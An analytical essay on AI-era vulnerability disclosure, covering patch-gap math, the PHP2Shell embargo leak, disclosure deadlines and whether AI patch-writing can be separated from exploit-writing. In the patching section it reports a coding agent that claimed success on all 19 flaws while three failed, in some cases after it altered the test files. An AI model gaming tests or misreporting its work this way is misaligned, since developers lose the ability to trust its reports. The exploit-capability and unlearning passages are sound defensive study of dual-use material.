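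Fixing the flaw now is better if the chance that attackers would otherwise have found and used it is above 9.6 ÷ 70, or about 14%. When exploits took 30 days, the threshold was below 1%. Faster patch diffing has therefore made the case for fixing a flaw much weaker, at least when attackers are sure to exploit the flaw once they see the patch.

Estimates of the chance of rediscovery from before the current AI models fall on both sides of that threshold. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them within a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* that people independently find 15–20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody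 else finds a flaw passes 14% after about two and a half years and reaches about a third after seven years, which is how long Lantern's flaw went unnoticed.

AI has very likely raised these rates. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that other people are increasingly finding the same flaws as Anthropic's models, though it gives no figure. Anthropic no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months. For reports made from January 2027, it will wait 30 days before publishing details of a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90.

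About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, or 22%, are marked as duplicates. These duplicates are only 4% of everything the models have found, but most of those findings haven't been checked or reported. The number is also hard to interpret as a yearly rate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only two duplicates in early September, so Anthropic probably caught up on its records in the autumn. Some of the entries marked as duplicates may also be repeats of the models' own findings.

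None of these figures measures how often attackers find the flaws that defenders find, which matters most. Attackers don't report their discoveries. The Outlook flaw that Microsoft fixed in November might be one that attackers and defenders found independently. Greig reports that a researcher, Benoît Sevens, discovered it using Claude, and attackers were already exploiting it. But Sevens may have found it by investigating those attacks.

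The 14% threshold also depends on two assumptions. The first is that every exposed day is equally harmful, but attackers often use a secret zero-day sparingly, while an exploit for a published flaw may be used against anyone who hasn't patched. If each exposed day after a patch did ten times as much harm, fixing the flaw now would do as much harm as 96 days of exposure, compared with 161 if attackers found it first, and the threshold would rise to about 60%. The second assumption is that attackers exploit every patch, but VulnCheck found that they exploit around 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. With both that figure and the tenfold harm, the threshold falls to about 0.8%, below even RAND's estimate for a single year.

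For most flaws, fixing still looks like the better choice, and it should remain so unless attackers start exploiting a much larger share of patches. If AI raised that share to 14%, the threshold would be about 8%, which is between the two yearly estimates of rediscovery. Whether fixing was still better would then depend on how much AI had also helped attackers find flaws on their own.

Rescorla's other condition, that programs run out of flaws, remains unproven. Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000 between early September and early November, but that total covers hundreds of projects, so it could keep rising even if the models had found nearly everything in some of them. Scanning one program repeatedly with better and better models would be a more useful test, because it would show whether each pass turned up fewer old flaws.

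### Machines that nobody can update quickly

Many medical and industrial devices can be updated only during planned maintenance, and some run software that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to test and approve a patch before its own staff can start installing it. The table applies the exposure formula to such machines, assuming that the patch comes out at a random point between two maintenance dates.

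| When the machine gets patches | Exposure, exploit on day 30 | Exposure, exploit after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched share halves every 7 days | 0.5 days | 9.6 days |
| Every 90 days | 20 days | 44.5 days |
| Once a year | 154 days | 182 days |
| Never (counted over one year) | 335 days | 364.5 days |

Faster exploits cause the largest relative increase in exposure for owners who install patches within a week or two, because those owners used to be nearly safe. A machine that gets patches once a year was already exposed most of the time, and an exploit that arrives 29.5 days sooner can't add more than 29.5 days to that exposure.

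The greater danger to machines that are slow to get patches is that exploits are becoming easier to write. An old infusion pump may have had dozens of known flaws for which nobody bothered to write an exploit. Xiao and colleagues expect devices like this to become more exposed as it gets easier to turn a patch into an exploit. The formula misses this because it assumes that an exploit will exist. If AI makes it worthwhile to exploit ten times as many of the flaws in a device that never gets updates, attackers will have ten times as many ways into it for as long as it is in use.

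Releasing patches faster does little to protect these machines, and finding more flaws in their software may put them at greater risk, since each fix reveals to attackers a flaw that the owner can't remove. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping the machines off the internet, separating them from the office network, or blocking known attacks before they reach the machines. A blocking rule can take effect within hours, without waiting for scheduled maintenance, but it may miss some versions of an attack.

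Anthropic exempts flaws in hard-to-update software, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure, from its shorter deadlines and will agree on a timetable with each vendor. If it published the details of a flaw on day 30, a plant that had to wait until maintenance on day 90 to install the patch would go 60 days without it while the details were public.

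## When to publish a fix: embargoes, public code and release schedules

A disclosure deadline like Anthropic's controls when the written details of a flaw are published, but in open-source software the fix itself is often public before users can install it. Developers can keep the fix private, release it sooner, disguise it, or get everyone who distributes the software to publish it at the same time. The developers of the programming language PHP tried simultaneous publication in October 2026, and information leaked at least four times in the final week.

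### Fixes that anyone can read before release

Adam Barth, Saung Li and colleagues measured the problem in Firefox in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011). Firefox's developers added security fixes to the public code along with all their other changes. But observers could recognize many of the fixes because they referred to bug reports that outsiders could not open. On 260 of 300 days of work on Firefox 3, an observer could have picked out a security fix immediately.

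Mozilla then made the descriptions vaguer. Barth and colleagues showed that machine learning could still pick out likely security fixes from other clues, such as who wrote each change. An attacker who read at most two changes a day would have had five extra months to exploit vulnerabilities over an eight-month period. The researchers concluded that disguising fixes further was unlikely to work, and that projects should keep security fixes secret until they are ready to release them. An AI model can read every change, not just the two a day that a person could reasonably manage.

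Firefox's fixes still appear in public code before they are released, and the median wait was 19 days in the sample that Xiao and colleagues studied. Mozilla's move from monthly to roughly weekly point releases should shorten that wait considerably. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day and goes into the next release, it waits half the interval on average, or about 15 days with monthly releases and three and a half with weekly ones. The measured wait was longer than 15 days, perhaps because some fixes missed the next release. In 2023 Google moved Chrome, whose code is also mostly public, from fortnightly to weekly security updates and expected fixes to reach users 3.5 days sooner on average, which matches this calculation. But even three days is long enough for a model that can exploit some patches within hours.

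Developers can also shorten the gap by publishing the code later. If Lantern's developers had kept their fix out of the public code until 27 March, the day before the release, the hospital's patch gap would have been 73 days instead of 91. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, advises maintainers of PHP projects to prepare fixes this way, in a private copy of the code on the hosting site GitHub. But GitHub doesn't run a project's automatic tests on such copies, so developers have to run the tests themselves. Fewer people also see the fix before users install it.

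Anil Madhavapeddy's report from August suggests that someone may react to a public fix within minutes. OCaml developers had publicly shared a fix so that they could discuss it, which normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. About ten minutes later, according to the passage Willison quotes, a website received suspicious requests of a kind that tests for a common type of flaw. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code.

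That is a reasonable guess, especially since Google later found attackers running software that reacts to patch announcements. But automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws, so some of these requests might have arrived anyway. A count from the days before the fix would show whether requests had increased. The report also doesn't establish that anyone had a working exploit, that AI was involved, or that an attacker broke into anything.

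Madhavapeddy's other finding, that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough description, matters more for embargoes. Schneier quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that this would have allowed attacks well before the public patch. If so, keeping the code private is not enough, because attackers could find the flaw from a rumour. However, Madhavapeddy already knew about the flaw, so the agents may have had a better description than a rumour would provide. The PHP case, two months later, showed what was possible with a much vaguer hint.

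### PHP2Shell

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The two flaws known as PHP2Shell were in its memory management and error handling, and under the right conditions they let an outsider run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, and each possible fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

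AI-assisted research made the flaw urgent. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, Calif reported that attackers could use the memory flaw to run code on servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. On 24 August, a third company, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it.

PHP's developers then kept the flaw secret for 71 days, partly because PHP publishes source code, while most people install a version that someone else has packaged. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors. The team also helped prepare fixes for PHP versions it no longer supports, and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare on rules to protect sites that would be slow to patch. Nils Adermann,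 a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 companies were involved.

The secrecy broke down in the last week. Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software packages, was helping to prepare the fix. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises the account of Dan Lorenc, who runs the company. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard had no details yet, but that night it found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model.

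The next day, somebody tried to use PHP2Shell on one of the decoy machines that Amazon runs to record attacks. Moses, writing for Amazon, reports that the attempt came through a commercial anonymisation network. On 20 October a Hacker News forum user posted the flaws' CVE numbers, apparently without knowing about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. About five hours later Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread.

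The table adds times from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory flaw | PHP Foundation |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears a hint and finds the flaw | Lorenc |
| **17 October** | **First known attack attempt** | Moses |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | CVE numbers circulate online | PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes its video by mistake | Constantin |
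| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes builds containing the fix | Barnes |
| 21 October, 08:36 | First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | GreyNoise |
| **21 October, about 14:00** | **PHP releases the patches** | Barnes |
| 28 October, 05:14 | First successful attack on GreyNoise's sensors | GreyNoise |

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. The forum post gave the release date planned at the time, 22 October, but PHP then moved the release forward by a day because of the leak. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) treats the post's date as a mistake.

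In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) dates the start of the rumours to 19 October, a day earlier than the Foundation does. The Foundation wrote that all went well until two days before the planned release, and counting back from the actual release gives the wrong day. But Lorenc also remembers news starting to leak on the 19th, so people may have been talking privately before the forum post.

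The accounts of the first attack can be reconciled. The Foundation had found no working exploit by the time of the release. Amazon recorded an attempt four days earlier, but it was on a decoy and might not have worked on a real server. GreyNoise could have missed it because it runs different decoys. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that large-scale attempts began only after the patches were out.

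### Did a leaked fix, a rumour or independent discovery come first?

Chainguard's builds and the forum post both came after the first known PHP2Shell attack, so the attacker cannot have learned about PHP2Shell from either. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, which makes independent discovery plausible. Calif was working within OpenAI's programme and may have used the same models, so the coincidence is a little less striking, but attackers can use those models too.

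The timing is weak evidence of a leak. If an outsider had been equally likely to start using the flaw on any day of the 71-day embargo, they would have had only about a 6% chance of starting in the last four days. A leak was more likely towards the end, as more people learned about the flaw and distributors received the fix. But one attempt is very little evidence, and nobody has publicly identified who made it.

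The leaked fix might explain the activity that GreyNoise saw on 21 October, which began 55 minutes after Chainguard published its builds. However, Calif's video had been circulating for more than twelve hours by then. The Foundation said the video sped up exploit development, although none of the exploits it checked worked.

Chainguard's discovery is better evidence than Madhavapeddy's of how much a rumour can help someone find a flaw. Chainguard seems to have been told little more than the name of a very large program, PHP, yet it found the flaw in one night. But Chainguard is a security company with good tools, and it learned which of its findings matched the original report only after it received the details on 17 October. An attacker would care less about finding the same flaw, because any serious flaw in PHP would be useful.

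### Whether Chainguard should have waited

Lorenc gave three reasons for publishing early: Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other security companies had reported attacks. Adermann replied that those companies had seen probes and attempts to exploit the flaws, but no confirmed success. Lorenc also says that Chainguard notified the group immediately, while Adermann says that it did not communicate with the PHP team. Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong because somebody is always probing, so if probes justified ending an embargo, any embargo could be ended.

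Amazon's report, published the day after the release, gives Lorenc some support, since somebody had been trying to use the flaws for days. But although Chainguard's decision protected the people who used its builds, it also gave every attacker a compiled copy of the fix, while most other users had to wait six more hours. PHP had reserved the right to release early if attacks began, so Lorenc could have pressed for everyone to publish together. But other distributors were still packaging the fix, and an earlier release would have left many of their users with no easy way to install it.

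The six hours seem to have made little difference, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Servers normally place programs at unpredictable locations in memory, which stopped most of the supposed exploits. The security company VulnCheck had found a way around this protection by 23 October but described the work as "far from trivial" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). An attacker using AI might have been able to exploit an easier flaw within six hours.

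### What the embargo achieved

Whittaker says the embargo probably prevented many break-ins, but also that defenders were lucky the flaws were so hard to exploit. Both helped, because GreyNoise didn't see an attack succeed until about a week after the release, and packages were ready for anyone who wanted to patch during that week.

On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed release. The first figure probably overstates how many services were vulnerable, because some distributors add a fix without changing the version number. Still, researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls.

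The leaks also caused outages without any attack. Before the patches were out, the European Union's cybersecurity team advised organisations to consider disconnecting internet-facing applications if they could not patch immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Users lost access whether or not a site would have been attacked, but the early warnings probably also saved some sites from attack.

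### How long an embargo should last

Organisations that find or fix flaws follow very different rules.

| Organisation | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's team that looks for flaws in widely used software | Vendor has 90 days to release a fix, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw; details follow 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | Details after 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 for others, instead of 90 |
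| Linux kernel security team | Can hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases |
| Chrome | Bug reports may stay closed until most users have the fix |
| Microsoft | Fixes usually wait for the second Tuesday of the month |

For PHP2Shell, the 90-day limit, if applied from 11 August, would have expired on 9 November, 19 days after PHP released the patches. Anthropic's new 30-day limit would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the patches. Unless Anthropic had made an exception for PHP, attackers would have had the details of a flaw in most of the world's websites before there was an official fix.

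Yet the PHP case also shows why researchers set deadlines. PHP's developers knew about the memory flaw for nearly two years but made fixing it their top priority only when outsiders demonstrated an attack. A deadline in 2024 might have forced them to choose one of the imperfect fixes.

The kernel team's limit avoids part of this conflict because it starts only when a fix is ready. Developers can take the time they need to write the fix, after which distributors have only a week or two to prepare their packages. That may be too short for a project like PHP, where the work included old versions and cloud companies that its team had no contact with. A short limit leaves less time for somebody to leak or rediscover the flaw. If Torvalds is right that bugs found by AI are not really secret, a long embargo mostly keeps defenders from learning about them.

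An embargo is also more likely to leak when more organisations know about the flaw. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking something before the release. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with ten organisations and about 39% with 100. Legal duties to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting can enlarge the group. But a small group leaves out distributors, whose users then have to wait for an update after the fix is public.

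Microsoft gives selected security companies advance information about its fixes so that they can prepare defences. In 2025, attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software at about the time it released the first patches. Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked from the programme, and later stopped giving some Chinese participants working proofs of concept.

Because even a small hint can help attackers find a flaw, some kinds of openness are also riskier. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. It gives no technical details, and it does this to alert companies that will have to pass on the fix. Attackers gain little from hearing that Windows has another flaw, since they already search Windows constantly, but they learn more from the name of a small, rarely examined program. In its guide,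 the PHP Foundation accepts announcing the date of a coming security release but advises maintainers never to name the component, symptom or versions. Chainguard's experience suggests that even the project's name can be enough of a hint to find the flaw.

### Disguised and encrypted patches

A developer who can't keep a fix private may try to make it look routine. The PHP Foundation's guide recommends describing changes neutrally while work is under way, but strongly advises against silent fixes, which are released without an advisory. Most people don't update their software often, and the tools that warn them about dangerous versions rely on advisories. Composer, which installs PHP packages, also refuses by default to select versions that an advisory lists. These protections don't work when a fix is silent, but an attacker can still compare the old and new versions. The guide therefore recommends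 publishing the advisory within minutes or hours of the release.

Disguising fixes also seems to work less well than it used to. Uninformative notes did not stop the agent that Pu and colleagues tested on Linux fixes. The researchers had already selected these fixes, whereas an attacker would first have to find them among thousands of ordinary changes. But Barth and colleagues had shown fifteen years earlier that software could narrow that search.

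Some fixes are now unintentionally released with little public warning because CVE numbers and advisories are delayed. The maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, reports that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. The project releases its fixes anyway, with a placeholder for the number. GitHub also takes days or weeks to review advisories before passing them to tools that warn users. AI is one cause of the backlog. Rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something worth looking at.

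A vendor whose source code is private could also obfuscate the compiled patch by rewriting the program so that the old and new versions differ almost everywhere. Brumley and colleagues considered this in 2008. It would make finding the relevant code, already the hardest part of binary diffing, even harder. But it would also make updates bigger and faults harder to trace, and it would work badly with hotpatching, which relies on small changes. Microsoft's releases of a thousand fixes already hide each fix among many others with no extra work.

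Brumley and colleagues also proposed encrypting patches. A vendor would send every computer the encrypted patch in advance, then publish a short key to decrypt it. Nobody could study the patch before the key came out, and computers could all install it at nearly the same time. This was meant to solve a delay in Windows Update. It took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new patch, and anyone who downloaded it early could attack computers that didn't have it yet.

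Encrypting patches would help most with home computers and phones, which can install updates without testing them first, but these are already among the fastest devices to update. It would do little for the hospital in the Lantern example, which can't test a patch until it can open it. Attackers would also learn that the product has a flaw when the encrypted patch arrives.

### Releasing the fix without the details

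Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch is released to publish details of the flaw, and Chrome's developers keep bug reports closed, to give users time to update before attackers learn those details. This helps less when an AI model can work out the flaw from the code, as Mythos Preview often did in Anthropic's Firefox test without seeing an advisory. Withholding details probably helps more with compiled software, since GPT-5.5 had much more trouble with the Ubuntu updates.

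Without details of a flaw, administrators can't tell whether it affects the way they use the software, and security companies can't easily write rules to block attacks. The PHP project reduced this problem by giving firewall companies the details privately. A rule that runs on a firewall company's own servers protects its customers without giving attackers a patch to compare, though attackers may learn something by testing what the rule blocks.

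According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals for open-source projects are private development, continuous releases, and blocking rules at content delivery networks. This combination suits software whose users install updates automatically. PHP could adopt private development fairly easily, but frequent releases would give its distributors more work, and many server operators would skip them.

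By contrast, PHP disclosed a third flaw before it had released a fix. Its advisory, published on 23 October, two days after the main patches, told users to turn off one setting in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that the Foundation thought an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings. Users who had followed the earlier advice were already protected, and distributors avoided a second emergency in the same week.

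The drawback was that the flaw was public long before the update was ready. PHP was still preparing the update on 19 November, 27 days after the advisory, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Anyone who had missed the advice about the setting remained exposed, and attackers could learn of the flaw without comparing patches.

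## Whether an AI that writes patches can be kept from writing exploits

PHP's memory flaw was repaired only after someone demonstrated an attack. Most repairs involve some attack on a smaller scale, because the surest way to test a fix is to try to get past it. This makes it hard to build an AI that is good at repairing software but bad at attacking it, although some parts of repair overlap with attack much more than others.

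### The parts of a repair

| Task | In Lantern's case | Does an attacker need the same skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Notice that nothing checks the caption's length | Yes, unless a patch or advisory has given the flaw away |
| Reproduce it | Make a photo that crashes the program | Yes |
| Locate the cause | Trace the crash back to the routine that copies captions | Mostly, though an attacker cares more about what the flaw allows than about what the code should have done |
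| Write the fix | Reject captions over 200 characters | No |
| Check that the flaw is gone | Try the photo again, then look for other ways to cause the same failure | No for the retry, yes for the search |
| Check that nothing else broke | Open ordinary photos | No |

Lantern's developers never have to go further than the crash, so nothing in the table requires them to build an exploit.

Checking the fix leads a developer back to looking for ways to attack the program. Suppose Lantern also reads captions when it makes thumbnails, using a separate routine that has the same mistake. The researcher's photo no longer crashes the viewer, so the patch seems to work. Only someone who looks for another way to attack Lantern will find the mistake in the thumbnail routine.

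### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. There, their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on challenges built from real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws (early reports said 70). According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 and patched 43, or 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

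DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure covers any successful task, including assessing someone else's bug report, so it isn't the cost of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them fixed. That money also paid for finding the flaws and for several teams to do the same work.

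The scoring favoured repair. A patch earned three to six points, and an input that proved a flaw was real earned one or two, with more for early submissions (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The input was a proof of concept that only had to make the program fail, usually by crashing it, so nobody had to write an exploit. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the machines attacked their opponents' software as well as patching their own.

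In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that its own system had triggered. The organisers dropped this rule because it held back systems that wrote good patches but were poor at finding flaws. In the final, they tested each patch against the proofs of concept from all the teams.

Three of the seven systems also tried to patch flaws that they could not trigger. Their designers considered this risky, so they limited the number of such patches and submitted them late. Patching this way can work when the mistake is obvious. One program contained five versions of the same error, and three systems fixed some that they had never triggered. But in another program, four flaws went unpatched because no system had triggered them.

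The systems found real flaws too. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. According to Trail of Bits, the teams wrote three of the 11 patches without a proof of concept. Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists who continued for a further prize had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026.

### What the laboratories now offer

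Google DeepMind introduced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Google has since made it a managed service for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks.

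According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), OSS-Fuzz supplies an input that crashes the program, and CodeMender finds the cause and writes a patch. Automatic checks then confirm that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on that input and still passes its tests. For now, a Google engineer also reviews each patch before the project receives it.

OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the company's agent, which searches a customer's code for flaws, tries to confirm them in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. If the customer gives it a running copy of the software, the agent can also write working proofs of concept. Over 30 days, it scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical flaws.

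According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Claude Security uses the company's public models, including Opus 4.8, to scan code and suggest patches. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* adds that Claude looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and writes a test for each patch, which the customer's staff then review.

Claude Security's users patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That is more than three times as many as open-source projects patched in seven months of receiving Anthropic's reports. The flaws Claude Security's users patched may have been less serious on average, but a company fixing its own code also doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

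### Patches that look right and fail

*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if the program compiles with it, the original input no longer triggers the flaw, and the program's existing tests pass. Google automates roughly the same checks, but a plausible patch can still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often plausible patches fail human review. They gave two simple patching agents, both running a Claude model from early 2025, a proof of concept for each of the competition's planted flaws. The agents produced 110 plausible patches, and human reviewers rejected 46 of them. Some rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause, or closed one route to the flaw and left others open. One made an image program draw the wrong colours along edges. The model fees were about $340, and reviewing the patches took two person-weeks.

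Patch accuracy varied widely among the competing systems. About 84% of the winner's patches were correct, compared with only 23% of those from the fourth-placed team, which had submitted bursts of invalid patches.

*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer patching tool. Of 51 patches that stopped the original proof of concept from working, 17 broke something the program was supposed to do, 17 did the same job as the developers' fix, and 17 blocked the reported problem but did less than the developers' fix.

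AI agents are also poor judges of their own patches. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on 19 Java flaws from DARPA's competition. The best system designed specifically for patching fixed 13. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 16 but reported success on all 19. In the other three, the patched program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files. The study counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, so a reviewer might have rejected some of the 16 as well.

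Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulnRepairEval*, used a harder test, counting a repair only if it stopped a real exploit for the flaw. They tested 12 models on 23 flaws in Python software. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed five, and the models fixed about 7% on average. These models are now old, and most of their failures came from changing the wrong part of the code, so the result is weak evidence about how today's patches fail. A patch that breaks the whole program could also pass the test, because it would stop the exploit.

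Averaging these figures into one error rate for AI patches would be a mistake. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of 33 studies, does not average them because each rate depends on which patches the researchers examined and how they checked them. But several teams, using different tools, have found that a large share of plausible patches are wrong.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that attacking a patch improves it. It used one AI agent to repair 101 known flaws and another to attack each repair. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way to trigger the flaw after the patch had blocked the original one, and the repairing agent then had to block the new one too.

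The researchers tested the final patches against a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen. The patches blocked 84.7% of them, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code working in a single pass, so the contest between the two agents removed about 30% of the gaps that a single pass left. The researchers also found 14 gaps that human developers had left in official fixes. Maintainers had later closed them, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

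### The argument that repair and attack are inseparable

Results like these support a simple argument. A good repair must be verified, verifying it requires triggering the flaw, and triggering a flaw is most of the work of exploiting it. If so, an AI that repairs software well has most of the skill needed to write exploits, and anything that made it worse at attack would make its patches worse too.

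The need for verification is hard to dispute when reviewers reject four in ten plausible patches.

Verifying a patch usually requires an input that triggers the flaw, but the AI that writes the patch doesn't have to produce that input. A researcher's report often includes one as a proof of concept, and a fuzzer can find one by randomly changing inputs, which requires no knowledge of exploits. When Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on the competition's 63 planted flaws, it triggered 34. It triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules that random changes break. Google's arrangement fits this pattern, since it offers automatic patches only for memory errors in C and C++ programs.

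However, a ready-made trigger supports only the weaker kind of check. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass every test of this kind and still leave attackers another way to reach the flaw. The stronger check used by Iranmanesh and colleagues needs new triggers aimed at each new patch, so a person or an AI has to be good at finding them.

In well-defended software, most of the work of exploiting a flaw comes after triggering it, at least for the models that the public could use in mid-2026. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.8 triggered two-thirds of the Firefox and Windows flaws but exploited only two of them.

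For other flaws the claim is close to true. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) had security experts rate proofs of concept from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work each one completes. A level 1 proof of concept shows only that someone can reach the flaw, as Lantern's crashing photo does. A level 4 proof of concept already does the harm or needs only a trivial change to do it. The study then asked two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from.

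| What the proof of concept gives an attacker | Flaws | DeepSeek: exploits without it, then with it | MiMo: exploits without it, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: a strong, reusable means of attack | 24 | 14, then 17 | 11, then 18 |
| Level 4: the harm itself, or nearly | 27 | 15, then 26 | 21, then 26 |

Given a proof of concept, both models scored almost perfectly on level 4 flaws, but neither wrote an exploit for any of nine level 1 flaws. How close a repair tool that writes proofs of concept is to being an exploit tool therefore depends on what it is repairing. For flaws that let an outsider run commands on a web server, a proof of concept tends to be close to an exploit, while a crash in a modern browser is usually far from a working attack. Withholding the proof of concept would have offered limited protection, because the models exploited more than half of the level 4 flaws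 using only a written description and the source code.

### Whether the gap will last

The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it may only reflect what models could do when they were tested. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview exploited half of the flaws it triggered. In Lee and Brumley's tests on Chrome's engine, the public models got further than a crash mainly on one family of flaws, while Mythos Preview succeeded on several.

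Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview exploited a Chrome flaw in a way that Lee and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complicated. They write that the best models of February 2026 could barely write exploits even with most defences turned off. In May, they expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, and the six-month mark passed in late November.

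Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. This is a better argument that the two skills can't be separated than the one about triggers. Exploiting a flaw may take much more work than triggering it, but a model that is good enough at programming can do that work too. An AI company that improves its coding models for ordinary customers will therefore also make them better at attacking software, even if it doesn't intend to.

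Software defences can counter this by adding to the work that remains after a crash. When ExploitGym turned the standard defences back on, more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits stopped working. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model ran on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. It caused about 600 crashes but took full control of only ten programs. Many of those crashes probably came from bugs that nobody could exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the model failed to exploit a bug that could be exploited. It does show that an AI can trigger many crashes for every serious attack it produces. Whether that remains true depends on whether defences improve as fast as the models do.

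### Separating by skill

If developers can't rely on the gap, they could try to separate repair from attack by a model's skills, what it is allowed to output, who can use it, or when they can use it. Separating them by skill is the hardest.

One approach is unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no current method reliably makes a model forget hazardous knowledge when an adversary may have access to the model itself. Even with a perfect method, developers would struggle to decide what to remove, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, reproduce them and understand their causes. Developers could remove only the skills used in later stages of an attack, such as getting past an operating system's defences, but a model might work these out again if they come from general programming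 ability.

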